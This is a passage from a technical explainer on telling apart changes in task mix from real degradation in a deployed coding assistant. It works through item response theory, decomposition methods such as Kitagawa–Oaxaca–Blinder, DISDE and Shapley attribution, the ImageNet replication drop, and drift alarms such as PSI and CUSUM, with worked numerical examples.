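Imperfect labels do more than add noise. Suppose more hard tasks arrive in the second week and the assistant stays the same, so that it still solves 80% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones. A rater labels 75% of the easy tasks and 75% of the hard ones correctly. The team would then see this:

| | Tasks labelled hard | Success on "easy" tasks | Success on "hard" tasks |
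|---|---|---|---|
| Week one | 75 of 200 | 76% | 60% |
| Week two | 95 of 200 | 71% | 52% |

The number of hard tasks rose by 40, from 50 to 90, but the number labeled hard rose by only 20. The assistant also seems to have got worse at tasks with either label, because a larger share of the tasks under each label are now truly hard. Poor labels therefore make a difficulty shift look partly like degradation. A team can check for this by running the panel on some tasks with each label to see whether the "easy" tasks got harder too.

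### Differential item functioning

Even a perfect panel measures only how hard a task is for the panel, and the assistant may have different weaknesses. Differential item functioning, the test designers' check that compares groups after matching them on ability, can reveal them. In the notation of item response theory, a task shows it when

P(success | θ, group A) ≠ P(success | θ, group B)

Suppose large models solve a payment task 80% of the time and small models 50% of the time. The gap may only mean that large models are better at everything. But if the gap is still 30 points between large and small models that each solve 70% of the other tasks, the payment task favours large models.

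With the Rasch model, an evaluator can fit difficulties for each group separately and use anchors to put them on one scale. The shift for a task is

Δb = (b_B − b_A) − average of (b_B − b_A) over the anchors

The evaluator divides Δb by its standard error to see whether chance could explain it. The test detects only relative differences, so if a system gets worse at everything by the same amount, its estimated ability falls and no single task stands out.

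A team monitoring one assistant rather than a group learns little from a single attempt at a task, so it has to pool tasks of the same type. Suppose 30 payment tasks arrive, and the team estimates their difficulty at 0 from the panel's results and the assistant's ability at 0.85 from the anchors. The assistant should solve about 21. If it solves only 12, the gap is more than three standard errors. Running the old version on the same 30 tasks would show whether this weakness is new.

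Translating a question can change its difficulty relative to other questions. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, ran 102 models on MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages, and treated each language as a group. Their anchors were the quarter of the problems whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages. Depending on the language, 34 to 63% of the other problems were significantly harder or easier than in English, after allowing for each language's overall difficulty. The average was 48%, and the rate was highest for Swahili and Telugu.

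The average shift in difficulty was 1.14 logits, up or down. If a model has a 70% chance of solving the English problem, an increase of that size would lower its chance to about 43%. With about 100 models, estimation error alone would produce an average apparent shift of at least 0.2, so most of the measured shift is probably real. On a translated version of the knowledge test MMLU, 32% of questions shifted on average. All the models had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger ones may handle translations more consistently. But if a product gains many Swahili-speaking users, difficulty labels calibrated on English requests will probably be wrong for many of the new requests.

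### Equal totals and opposite strengths

Differential item functioning needs groups that someone has chosen in advance. Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, looked for differences without choosing groups first. The latent space item response model (LSIRM) adds one term to the Rasch model:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b − d

The software places every AI model and every question on a two-dimensional map, and d is the distance between a model and a question. A model is more likely to answer nearby questions correctly than distant ones of the same difficulty.

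Luo and colleagues fitted this to the results of 1,348 language models on 5,761 questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A fine-tuned version of Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini got 3,253 questions right, and a DeepSeek model with 70 billion parameters got 3,239. But on 2,158 questions, more than a third of the total, only one of the two was right. The Phi model answered 92% of the questions about the order of adjectives correctly, compared with 56% for the DeepSeek model. On questions about geometric shapes, the Phi model scored 22% and the DeepSeek model 56%.

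Some apparent strengths come from answering habits rather than skill. On Web of Lies, a set of yes-or-no puzzles, the model BgGPT got all 122 puzzles with the answer "Yes" right and all 128 with the answer "No" wrong. The data show only whether each answer was right, but a model that always says "Yes" would produce this pattern. If "Yes" became the right answer to 70% of the puzzles, such a model's score would rise from 49% to 70%, even if the puzzles were no easier. When Luo and colleagues removed the part of each model's score that they linked to particular correct answers, the Phi model fell from 396th to 814th place and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th.

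The scoring method can strengthen these patterns. In a separate test on 18 models, questions with the same correct answer clustered more closely on the map when evaluators scored the option letters instead of the options' full text.

A change in the mix of tasks can produce the entire drop in the coding example if the assistant is better than the reference panel at some types of task and worse at others. Suppose half of the first week's tasks concern websites and half concern databases. The panel solves 70% of each type, so both get the same difficulty. The assistant solves 90% of the website tasks and 50% of the database tasks, or 70% overall. In the second week, 70% of the tasks concern databases. The panel still solves 70% of all tasks, but the assistant, which hasn't changed, solves 62%. A team with a single difficulty number for each task would conclude that the tasks were as hard as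 before and that the assistant had degraded. If it had also recorded each task's type, it would see that the assistant's success rate on each type was the same in both weeks.

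## Splitting a drop into changed tasks and changed behaviour

Once every task has a label for its difficulty or type, a team can estimate how much of a drop came from a different mix of tasks and how much from lower success rates on tasks of the same kind. This *decomposition* needs only logged results, so it works even when nobody can run the old system. The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published the arithmetic in 1955, and the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published a regression version in 1973 to study wage gaps.

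### The Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition

Suppose the coding assistant's drop has two causes at once. More hard tasks arrive in the second week, and the assistant also solves fewer tasks of each kind:

| | Share of tasks, week one | Share of tasks, week two | Success, week one | Success, week two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 65% | 80% | 77% |
| Hard | 25% | 35% | 40% | 34% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 70% | 62% |

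Let p₁ and p₂ be the share of a kind of task in each week, and s₁ and s₂ the success rates on it. The change in the overall rate is then

S₂ − S₁ = Σ (p₂ − p₁) · s₁ + Σ p₁ · (s₂ − s₁) + Σ (p₂ − p₁) · (s₂ − s₁)

The three sums are the effect of the new mix at the old success rates, the effect of the new rates on the old mix, and the interaction between the two. In the example, a tenth of the traffic moved from tasks with an 80% success rate to tasks with a 40% rate, which lowers the overall success rate by 4.0 points. The success rate also fell by 3 points on the easy tasks and 6 on the hard ones, which lowers the overall rate by 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 6, or about 3.8 points. The interaction lowers it by another 0.3 points, because the rate fell more on the hard tasks and there are now more of them.

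The 3.8 points are the part of the drop that the labels don't explain, and they aren't necessarily degradation. A stricter checker, a concept shift or hard tasks that are harder than last week's would also lower the success rates within the two categories.

Both estimates are also noisy, with standard errors of about 2.0 points for the mix effect and 4.3 points for the rate effect at 200 tasks a week. The team has fair evidence that the change in task mix contributed to the drop, but almost no evidence that the assistant got worse.

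Real requests change enough over time to affect performance. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compared models trained on older prompts with models trained on prompts from the same period as the test. The models trained on older prompts lost more often as the number of months between their training prompts and the test grew. This result compares models with each other, so it doesn't measure how many points a single product would lose.

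### The choice of week and the choice of categories

Most analysts want two numbers, so they add the interaction to either the mix effect or the rate effect. If they measure the mix effect at week one's success rates, the changed mix accounts for 4.0 points of the drop and the lower rates for about 4.1. If they use week two's rates, the figures are 4.3 and about 3.8. *Model-Agnostic Decomposition of the Difference in Mean Response Between Two Groups* (2026) lists other options from economics, including averaging the two periods, weighting them by size and fitting one regression to the pooled data.

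The choice makes little difference here, but it can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the team sorts tasks by type instead, and an update makes the assistant much worse at websites and somewhat better at databases:

| | Week one | Week two |
|---|---|---|
| Website tasks solved | 80 of 100 | 30 of 60 |
| Database tasks solved | 60 of 100 | 94 of 140 |
| Total | 140 of 200 | 124 of 200 |

At week one's success rates, the shift towards database tasks lowered the assistant's overall success rate by 4.0 points, because databases were its weaker type. At week two's rates, the same shift raised it by 3.4 points, because databases had become its stronger type. The loss from changed success rates is therefore 4.0 points in the first calculation and 11.4 in the second.

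Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, looked for such reversals in the records of intensive-care patients. They formed 139 subsets and split the gap in death rates between men and women into a part due to the patients' measurements on admission and a remainder. When they switched the reference group, at least one part changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tables. Most of these reversals could be noise, since only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level. But they also show mathematically that reversals can occur with unlimited data and a correct model, and they recommend reporting the results for both reference groups.

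They see no general reason to prefer one reference group, but a team investigating a drop often has one, because it wants to know what the old system would have scored on the new tasks. The team can estimate that score by applying week one's success rates to week two's task mix, giving 66% in the easy-and-hard example. A paired rerun of week two's tasks on the old version measures it directly, without any labels.

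Finer categories can also change how the drop is split. In the easy-and-hard example, the assistant solved 20 of 50 hard tasks in week one and about 24 of 70 in week two. Suppose 10 of the hard tasks in week one and 22 in week two were very hard ones that it never solves. It then solved 20 of the 40 ordinary hard tasks in week one and 24 of the 48 in week two, which is 50% both times. With three categories, the change in task mix accounts for 6 of the 8 points of the drop instead of 4, and the apparent decline on hard tasks disappears.

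Regression lets a team use many labels at once, such as programming language, length and type of user, but it adds another arbitrary choice. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which decomposes changes in jobs' exposure to AI, points out that a regression has to leave out one category of each label as a baseline. Changing the baseline changes how much each category contributes, but not the label's total. The team can therefore report that programming language explains 3 points of the drop, but not that Python explains 2 of them. More flexible models don't remove such problems, and *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) warns about several popular methods that use them.

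### Comparing the weeks on the tasks they share

DISDE (Distribution Shift Decomposition), the method of Cai and colleagues, doesn't need categories. It compares success rates only on the kinds of task that are common in both periods. To do so, it defines a *shared distribution*, which gives a task of type x the weight

m(x) ∝ p₁(x) · p₂(x) / (p₁(x) + p₂(x))

This weight is large only if x is common in both weeks. In the easy-and-hard example, the shared mix is 70.5% easy and 29.5% hard. DISDE then goes from week one to week two in three steps:

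| Step | Success rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Week one's tasks, week one's success rates | 70.0% | |
| Shared mix, week one's success rates | 68.2% | −1.8 |
| Shared mix, week two's success rates | 64.3% | −3.9 |
| Week two's tasks, week two's success rates | 62.0% | −2.4 |

The change on like-for-like tasks accounts for 3.9 points of the drop. Another 1.8 points come from a larger share of tasks that were already common and hard in week one, and 2.4 points come from tasks more typical of week two. Cai and colleagues concede that the border between these two task-mix effects is somewhat arbitrary.

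The shares p₁ and p₂ aren't known for live requests, so the team estimates the weights by training a classifier to guess from the request alone which week a task came from. If π(x) is the estimated probability that the task came from week two, and both weeks have equally many tasks, each week-one task gets the weight π(x) and each week-two task the weight 1 − π(x). A task that could have come from either week counts a lot, while one that clearly belongs to a single week counts for almost nothing. In the example, a hard task from week one gets a weight of 0.58 and an easy one 0.46, which gives the week-one results a weighted success rate of 68.2%, as in the table.

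Cai and colleagues tested DISDE on a classifier that predicts from census data whether someone has a job. They trained it on data from West Virginia, and it was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and differs between the two states. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a changed relationship between people's characteristics and employment, and 0.8 and 1.4 points to the two changes in the mix of people. When they added education and retrained the classifier on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

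The test shows that DISDE can find a cause its designers planted, but also that its like-for-like term can easily mislead. A person with the same recorded characteristics was more likely to be educated in Maryland, so the comparison wasn't like for like. If a coding team leaves out a feature that matters, such as the size of the user's project, DISDE will count the resulting difference as a change in behaviour.

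The split also depends on how the model represents its inputs. Cai and colleagues trained two classifiers on the same labelled satellite images from before 2013 and tested both on the same labelled images from 2016 and later. Each lost about 7 points. One was trained in the ordinary way, and DISDE attributed its whole loss to a changed mix of images. The other was trained so that its internal features would look similar in both periods, and DISDE attributed 5.3 of its 7.0 lost points to a changed relationship between features and labels.

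The method also works on the output of language models. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) uses it to compare simulated consumers with real ones. A company can reweight a simulated panel that has too many young shoppers, but reweighting won't fix a model that overstates how much those shoppers want to buy.

### Dividing a drop among several causes

DISDE has only one term for changed behaviour and two for changed tasks. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) divides a change in performance among any number of causes, using the *Shapley value*, a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of a joint project among its contributors.

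Let V(C) be the change in performance if only the causes in the set C had changed. The order in which one adds causes affects how much each seems to contribute, so the method averages over every order:

contribution of d = average over all orders of [ V(causes before d, and d) − V(causes before d) ]

In the easy-and-hard example, the change in mix lowers the success rate by 4.0 points if it comes first and 4.3 if it comes second, so its average contribution is about 4.2 points. The change in success rates within each group accounts for about 3.9. In the earlier experiment, the model lost 4 tasks with a new prompt alone, 6 with a lower level of reasoning alone, and 16 with both. The same averaging would attribute 7 of the 16 lost tasks to the prompt and 9 to the reasoning level.

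The contributions always add up to the whole drop, which makes them easy to report, but averaging can hide opposite effects. In the website-and-database example, the changed mix accounted for a loss of 4.0 points in one order and a gain of 3.4 in the other, so its Shapley contribution is a loss of 0.3 points. A manager would conclude that the mix hardly mattered, when its effect depended on which version of the assistant handled the tasks. Quintero and colleagues make this objection to Shapley averages in general.

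Zhang and colleagues' method also requires knowing which variables influence which others. Suppose many users switch from Python to Rust, and requests in Rust tend to be longer. If the choice of language determines the length, only the choice of language has changed, and the resulting drop should be attributed entirely to it. A method that treats language and length as two separate changes would attribute part of the drop to each. Analysts generally can't tell from logs alone which way the influence runs, so they have to supply a diagram of the causes. The contributions add up to the drop even if the diagram is wrong, so a matching total doesn't show that the diagram is right.

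In their main test, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on hospitals in the Midwestern United States to predict which intensive-care patients would die, then applied it to hospitals in the South. The model's error, measured by the Brier score (the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome), rose by 0.0366. Their method attributed 0.0108 of that, or 29.5%, to a difference in patients' ages. The researchers had created most of the age difference by removing older patients from the training data, so they knew it was real, but they didn't know how much it truly contributed. When they added older patients back and retrained the model, the rise in error shrank by 36.6%.

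*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies the approach to programs that outline structures in medical scans. The approach can estimate how much performance would change if the labelling protocol changed but the scanners stayed the same, which is similar to estimating how much of a drop comes from a changed scoring rule.

### From one average to particular features and groups

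A team may know that the mix accounts for 4 points of the drop but not which tasks to look at. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) therefore works at two levels. It divides the features into a few basic ones, such as a patient's age and sex, and the rest, such as diagnoses. At the upper level, it replaces the old data with the new in three steps and measures how each one affects accuracy: first the basic features, then the other features given the basic ones, then the outcomes given all the features.

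At the lower level, they look for individual features that explain each effect. Performance usually changes more for some groups than for others. A feature gets a high score if a shift in that feature alone would reproduce this variation. The score is one minus the share of the variation that the shift fails to reproduce, much like the R² of a regression.

They tried this on a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% on patients in general and 53% on patients with heart failure. The upper level showed that most of the drop came from a different mix of patients. Comparing averages didn't reveal which differences mattered, because nearly every variable differed between the two groups. The lower level picked out two diagnoses related to drugs and mental health. Clinicians at the hospital found this plausible, since more than 80% of its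 heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use.

A second model, which predicted whether people had public health insurance, had a drop of similar size but with a different cause. Its accuracy fell from 84% in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mostly because the relationship between people's characteristics and their insurance changed. Annual income was by far the most important characteristic. The same income may have meant different things in the two states because of the cost of living.

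Feng and colleagues used 3,000 to 6,000 records from each population, far more than the coding team's 200 tasks a week. In their simulations, the usual way of estimating such terms gave confidence intervals that missed the true value too often, even with large samples. A team that plugs a machine-learning model's output into the formulas will probably trust the split too much.

Singh and colleagues designed SHIFT to need less data by testing yes-or-no hypotheses instead of estimating every contribution. It first tests whether performance has dropped by more than a chosen amount in any group above a minimum size, through either a changed mix of tasks or changed outcomes. If so, it tests whether a shift in a few variables is enough to explain the drop. A variable stays on the list of possible explanations unless the test rejects it. Tests reject few explanations when data is scarce, so a small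 team should expect a long list.

Three methods from 2026 address other gaps:

- Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, separate changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares a model's inputs. Either can make the inputs look different. They reproduce both kinds of change on older data with known answers to estimate the current performance and how much a repair would recover. In experiments with simulated faults, separating the two generally improved both estimates. A coding assistant might have the same problem if a broken search tool returned empty files and the requests seemed to have changed.
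- *TRACE* (2026) deals with a model that has been retrained as well as given new data. It bounds the change in the new model's performance on the *old* population, with separate terms for the data shift and for the retraining.
- *ShapShift* (2026) explains changes in a model's predictions through easily described subgroups. Its review of earlier work concludes that the other methods either assume a lot about causes or the form of the shift, or give only a coarse split.

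These methods mostly assume a fixed model and identify what changed in the data. None was designed for an AI agent whose provider may have changed the model, the prompt and the tools in the same week. For a live product, the term for changed outcomes also includes the effect of any change in the product itself.

### Why decomposition fails without overlap

All these methods need *overlap*, which means that the same kinds of task occur in both periods. To estimate what the old assistant would have scored on the new tasks, the team needs the old assistant's success rate on each kind of new task. If nobody sent a kind of task in the first week, the logs don't contain that rate.

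A small group of unfamiliar tasks can make the split useless. Suppose 20 of the second week's 200 tasks involve a payment service that launched over the weekend. From the first week's results, the team estimates that the old assistant would have solved 119 of the other 180. It could have solved anywhere from none to all of the 20 payment tasks, so its overall rate would have been between 59.5% and 69.5%. At the lower end, the changed mix of tasks accounts for more than the whole fall to 62%, and the assistant has improved. At the upper end, nearly the whole drop comes from lower success rates.

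Software usually returns a single number even when some of the new tasks are unlike any of the old ones. A regression extrapolates from the familiar tasks to the unfamiliar ones. DISDE gives the unfamiliar tasks almost no weight in its like-for-like term, so that term remains reliable, but it attributes failures on those tasks to the changed mix. Zhang and colleagues must assume that every value in the new data was possible in the old data, because the weights would otherwise be infinite. Cai and colleagues state that their decomposition is invalid if the two periods have no tasks in common.

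A coding team may want to record each task's language, length, project size and type of user so that it compares like with like, but the more it records, the fewer tasks have a counterpart in the other week. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) studied this problem in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, for medical and social research that compares people who received a treatment with people who didn't. They assumed *strict overlap*, meaning that everyone's chance of treatment given their characteristics stays between some η above 0 and 1 − η. They proved that as the number of characteristics grows, this assumption forces the two groups to be nearly identical in their average characteristics. As Peng Ding explains in his textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), recording more characteristics makes it more plausible that nothing important is missing,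 but less plausible that the groups overlap.

A classifier given the full text of each request could use trivial details, such as dates or version numbers, to tell the weeks apart. DISDE would then give nearly all tasks a weight close to zero. If only about 20 tasks in each week kept much weight, the standard error of the like-for-like change would be about 15 points. A team can check for this by looking at the classifier's probabilities before looking at the result. If most are near 0 or 1, the team should describe the tasks more coarsely or accept that it can't answer the question from the logs.

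A paired rerun on the new tasks avoids this problem, because the old version can attempt the 20 payment tasks now, even though nobody sent any in the first week.

### Capping what a difficulty shift can explain

Describing each task by its difficulty alone preserves much of the overlap, since two very different requests can be equally hard. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) use this idea to analyse benchmarks in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. In their description, a curve gives the model's chance of success at each difficulty z, and a benchmark score is the average of that curve over the difficulties of the benchmark's questions. Two benchmarks can therefore give the same model different scores because their questions differ in difficulty.

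They measure the difference between two sets of difficulties with the *Wasserstein distance*, W₁. It is the smallest average distance that one would have to move the questions along the difficulty scale to turn one set into the other. Suppose the gap between two models' success rates never changes by more than L per unit of difficulty. Then the gap on the benchmark differs from the gap on any target set of difficulties by at most

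L · W₁(benchmark, target)

If the gap on the target set is larger than this, the benchmark must rank the two models in the right order.

The same reasoning works for one model in two weeks. If its success rate at each difficulty hasn't changed, and the curve never rises or falls by more than L per unit, then

|S₂ − S₁| ≤ L · W₁(week one's difficulties, week two's difficulties)

Moving one task a distance d along the scale can change its chance of success by at most L · d. The overall rate is an average over the tasks, so the right-hand side limits how much of a drop a difficulty shift can explain.

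Under the Rasch model, the curve is steepest where the chance of success is 50%, and its slope there is 0.25 per logit. So L is 0.25 whatever the assistant's ability, and the team doesn't need the assistant's own results to calculate the cap. In the coding example, hard tasks are about 1.8 logits harder than easy ones. The two versions of the drop give:

| | Share of tasks that became hard | W₁ (logits) | Most that difficulty can explain | Measured drop |
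|---|---|---|---|---|
| More hard tasks, same assistant | 20% | 0.36 | 9.0 points | 8 points |
| Both changes at once | 10% | 0.18 | 4.5 points | 8 points |

If 20% of the tasks became hard, difficulty alone could have caused the drop. If only 10% did, at least 3.5 points of the drop must come from something else, though that could still be chance, since the standard error of the drop is 4.7 points.

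The cap depends on accurate difficulty estimates. If a rater labels a quarter of the tasks wrongly, the measured shift towards hard tasks halves, as in the earlier example of imperfect labels. The cap for the top row would then be 4.5 points, and the team would wrongly rule out difficulty as the full explanation. Chance raises the cap instead, by about 1.5 points on average, because two weeks of 200 tasks from the same source will differ a little. If the tasks' discrimination is 2 instead of 1, the curve can be twice as steep and the cap doubles. The cap also does not cover a model-specific shift, because a panel's difficulty estimates miss it.

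### Gaps in the range of difficulty

Sun and colleagues also prove a limit on what repeated testing can detect. They place a benchmark's questions on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and define G as the largest gap between neighbouring questions. Suppose a model improves by at least a across a range of difficulties of width w, and nowhere else. If w is no larger than G, the whole improvement can fall between two questions. In the worst case, no test can then detect the improvement more often than it raises a false alarm, however many times the team runs each question. If w is larger than G, enough repeated runs will detect the improvement.

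Swapping "before" and "after" makes this a theorem about declines. A stored set of tasks can miss a fault that affects only a narrow band of difficulty where it has no tasks, and running the same tasks more times won't help. The theorem describes the worst case, in which the success rate falls sharply at one edge of this gap and recovers at the other. Few real faults are likely to follow difficulty so neatly, and a gradual decline would also lower the success rate on neighbouring tasks.

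Sun and colleagues estimated the difficulties of the questions in 25 benchmarks, mostly by running 12 language models on each question up to 32 times. In 8 of the 25, the largest gap covered at least a tenth of the scale:

| Benchmark | Number of questions | Largest gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| AMC23 (school mathematics) | 40 | 22% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 164 | 17% |
| SWE-bench-Mini (software faults) | 50 | 15% |
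| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 6% |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 1,000 | 3% |

Benchmarks with more questions usually have smaller gaps in difficulty, but HumanEval has four times as many questions as AMC23 and a gap nearly as wide. To narrow the gaps, Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing questions until their estimated difficulty fell near the middle of a gap. On eight benchmarks, adding three such questions shrank the combined width of the three largest gaps by 21 to 39%. A team could extend its stored tasks in the same way, but a person has to check that the new tasks are sound.

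They also compared each benchmark with an even spread of difficulties, and 10 of the 25 differed from it by an average distance of at least a tenth of the scale. An even spread is a sensible default for someone who knows nothing about how people will use a model, but an operator who has the live traffic should compare the stored tasks with that instead.

### Why the rebuilt ImageNet test set was harder

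When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the ImageNet test set, classifiers lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy, and researchers have spent years separating the causes of that drop. Recht and colleagues attributed it mainly to slightly harder images. They had tried to prevent this by matching the two sets on *selection frequency*, the share of human annotators who agree that an image shows the object in its label. Images with a high selection frequency are easier for both people and classifiers.

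*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found a flaw in the matching. Only about ten annotators had judged each image, so the measured frequency was noisy. The new images came from a large pool of Flickr photographs, many of them poor examples of their label. An image from that pool with a high measured frequency was often a mediocre one that had scored well by chance. An original image with the same measured frequency was more likely to have a true frequency that high. The paper compares this to flipping a mix of ordinary coins and trick coins, ten times each, where the trick coins always land on heads. A few ordinary coins will also land on heads every time, and those flips alone can't distinguish them from the trick coins.

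This is regression to the mean, and fresh measurements should reveal it. Engstrom and colleagues had 40 annotators judge each image. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. In the first measurements, the new images had scored slightly higher, at 73% to 71%. When they reanalysed the first study's raw data and matched the images with five annotators each instead of ten, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise in the matching was the cause.

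They then split the drop as the coding team did, using selection frequency instead of difficulty. They attributed 8.1 points of the average 11.7-point drop to the difference in selection frequency. The remaining 3.6 points (plus or minus 1.5) could come from other differences between the images or from years of tuning classifiers to the old test set. Separating those two causes would require fresh images from exactly the same source as the originals, which nobody has.

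The 3.6-point estimate depends on the method used to correct for the noise that remains with 40 annotators. Without correction, 5.7 points stay unexplained, and with a standard correction called the jackknife, 4.6 points do. All three estimates leave less than half of the drop unexplained. They support the original diagnosis more than they contradict it, since both teams conclude that the new images were harder. Engstrom and colleagues also explain why careful matching did not prevent this.

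In a later reply, *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024), Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues argue that the scoring is to blame. Many of the photographs show several objects, but the benchmark accepts only one label per photograph, so a classifier that names the desk in a picture labelled "computer" gets no credit. When they tested 315 classifiers with a rule that takes as many guesses as an image has valid labels, the gap between the old and new sets shrank substantially.

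How much this can explain depends on how many more such pictures the new set contains. Anzaku and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, from 1,000 images of each set, that 30.0% of the old images and 34.4% of the new ones have several valid labels. If that is right, the change in mix can explain at most 4.4 points, even if classifiers got every single-label picture right and every other picture wrong. But the estimate is uncertain. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) relabelled the whole new set and found two or more valid labels on 48% of its images. The contributions of selection frequency and multiple labels also can't simply be added, because annotators may disagree more often about crowded pictures.

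## Alarms for drift in deployed systems

Reruns and decompositions help after someone suspects a drop. An operator who serves thousands of requests a day also wants software that flags possible drops. *Input alarms* compare recent requests with requests from a reference period and go off when they look different. *Outcome alarms* track graded results and go off when failures pile up. Engineers call both "drift detection", so a drift alert may mean the requests changed, the results got worse, or both.

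### Comparing recent requests with a reference

Lenders use the *population stability index* (PSI) to check whether their applicants still resemble earlier ones. The analyst sorts cases into bins and compares each bin's share in the reference period, pᵢ, with its share now, qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

The index is zero when the shares are the same, and a common rule is to raise an alarm above 0.2. When the coding assistant's tasks moved from 75% easy and 25% hard to 55% easy and 45% hard, the index was 0.18. That shift caused the whole 8-point drop, yet it would not have set off the alarm. If users moved from 80% Python and 20% JavaScript to 50% of each, and the two were equally easy for the assistant, the index would be 0.42 but the success rate would stay the same.

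*Two-sample tests* instead calculate how likely a difference at least as large as the observed one would be if both batches came from the same source. For a single number, such as the length of a request, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. For whole texts, engineers compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar texts get similar numbers. One test, maximum mean discrepancy, transforms the embeddings and measures the distance between the two batches' averages. The classifier that predicts which week a task came from can also serve as an alarm, because it can only do better than chance if the requests have changed.

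Small batches cause false alarms, particularly with PSI. With ten bins and a large reference set, chance alone produces an average index of about 9/n, where n is the batch size, or 0.18 with 50 cases. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) ran several alarms for 30 simulated days on census data that did not change. PSI gave a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150 and on 1.6 days with 200. Above 250 cases it gave almost none. The KS test averaged less than half a day of false alarms at every batch size. That is surprisingly low, because even one test a day at the 5% level should produce 1.5 false alarms on average over 30 days, and the data had 14 features. The counts were identical with and without a Bonferroni correction, so the experiment doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the correction reduces false alarms.

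### How often changed requests mean worse results

*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) was an early systematic test of input alarms, using simulated changes to collections of small images. The best method compared the classifier's output probabilities on a reference batch and a new batch. It detected 19% of the changes with 10 new images, 51% with 200 and 79% with 10,000. With 200 images, it detected 83% of the large changes but only 18% of the small ones.

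Some of the changes the alarm caught did no harm. The researchers trained a classifier on photographs of objects from one range of angles and tested it on the opposite range. The alarm went off, but accuracy didn't fall. It also went off for the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, although they are supposed to be random samples from the same source. The sixes slanted differently in the two sets, with a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion, but this made no noticeable difference to accuracy.

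Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, distorted images of handwritten digits in three ways and added three levels of fog to photographs. All six changes were visible to a person, but only the thickest fog and moving the digit consistently hurt performance by more than the researchers' tolerance. Moving the digit arguably looked the least harmful to a human eye.

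Production systems appear to have the same problem. Leest and colleagues cite studies in which the drift measures that engineers track correlate only weakly with drops in performance. A failed database join that removes a whole group of features may hardly affect performance, while a short delay in updating one feature may reduce it a lot. This evidence doesn't establish a general rate at which input alarms coincide with real drops, and there probably isn't one, because the rate depends on which changes occur and how the team sets its thresholds.

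Acting automatically on every correct alarm may not help either. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) studied models that learn from a continuous stream of data. In 14 of 29 configurations, the number of correct alarms correlated significantly with the model's error, and in 12 of those, more correct alarms went with higher error. The correlation doesn't prove that the alarms caused the higher error, but it is a reason to check performance before retraining.

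Rabanser and colleagues suggest having people label the recent inputs that a classifier most confidently assigns to the new period, then measuring the model's accuracy on those. In their experiments, this took a hundredth to a thousandth as many labels as labeling the full sample.

### Following graded results

The traditional outcome alarm is the *control chart*, which plots each period's success rate and marks a limit three standard errors from the usual rate. For a success rate of 70% on 200 tasks a week, the lower limit is 60.3%, so the 62% week would not raise an alarm. If the true rate stayed at 70%, the weekly rate would fall below the limit by chance less than once in ten years. If the true rate fell to 62% and stayed there, the chart would take a little over three weeks on average to detect the drop.

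A control chart judges each week separately, so several mediocre weeks in a row may never set it off. The *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, carries evidence forward:

Xₜ = max(0, Xₜ₋₁ + Wₜ)

A CUSUM keeps a running total, X, which starts at zero. Each failure adds a positive score W, each success adds a negative one, and the alarm goes off when X reaches a chosen limit h. X can't fall below zero, so a long run of successes can't build up and hide a later decline. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, simulated surgeons with an expected death rate of 10% who lost six patients in a row after 93 ordinary operations. At the hundredth patient, the CUSUM was over its limit in every simulation. A popular chart that adds up expected minus actual deaths, and can fall below zero, was over its limit in 32% of them.

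ADWIN (adaptive windowing), published by Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà in 2007, doesn't need a baseline set in advance. It keeps a window of recent results and repeatedly splits it into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than chance would plausibly explain, it drops the older results and reports a change. ADWIN, the control chart and the basic CUSUM all respond to the raw success rate, so harder tasks will trigger them as readily as a worse assistant.

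### Adjusting the chart for difficulty

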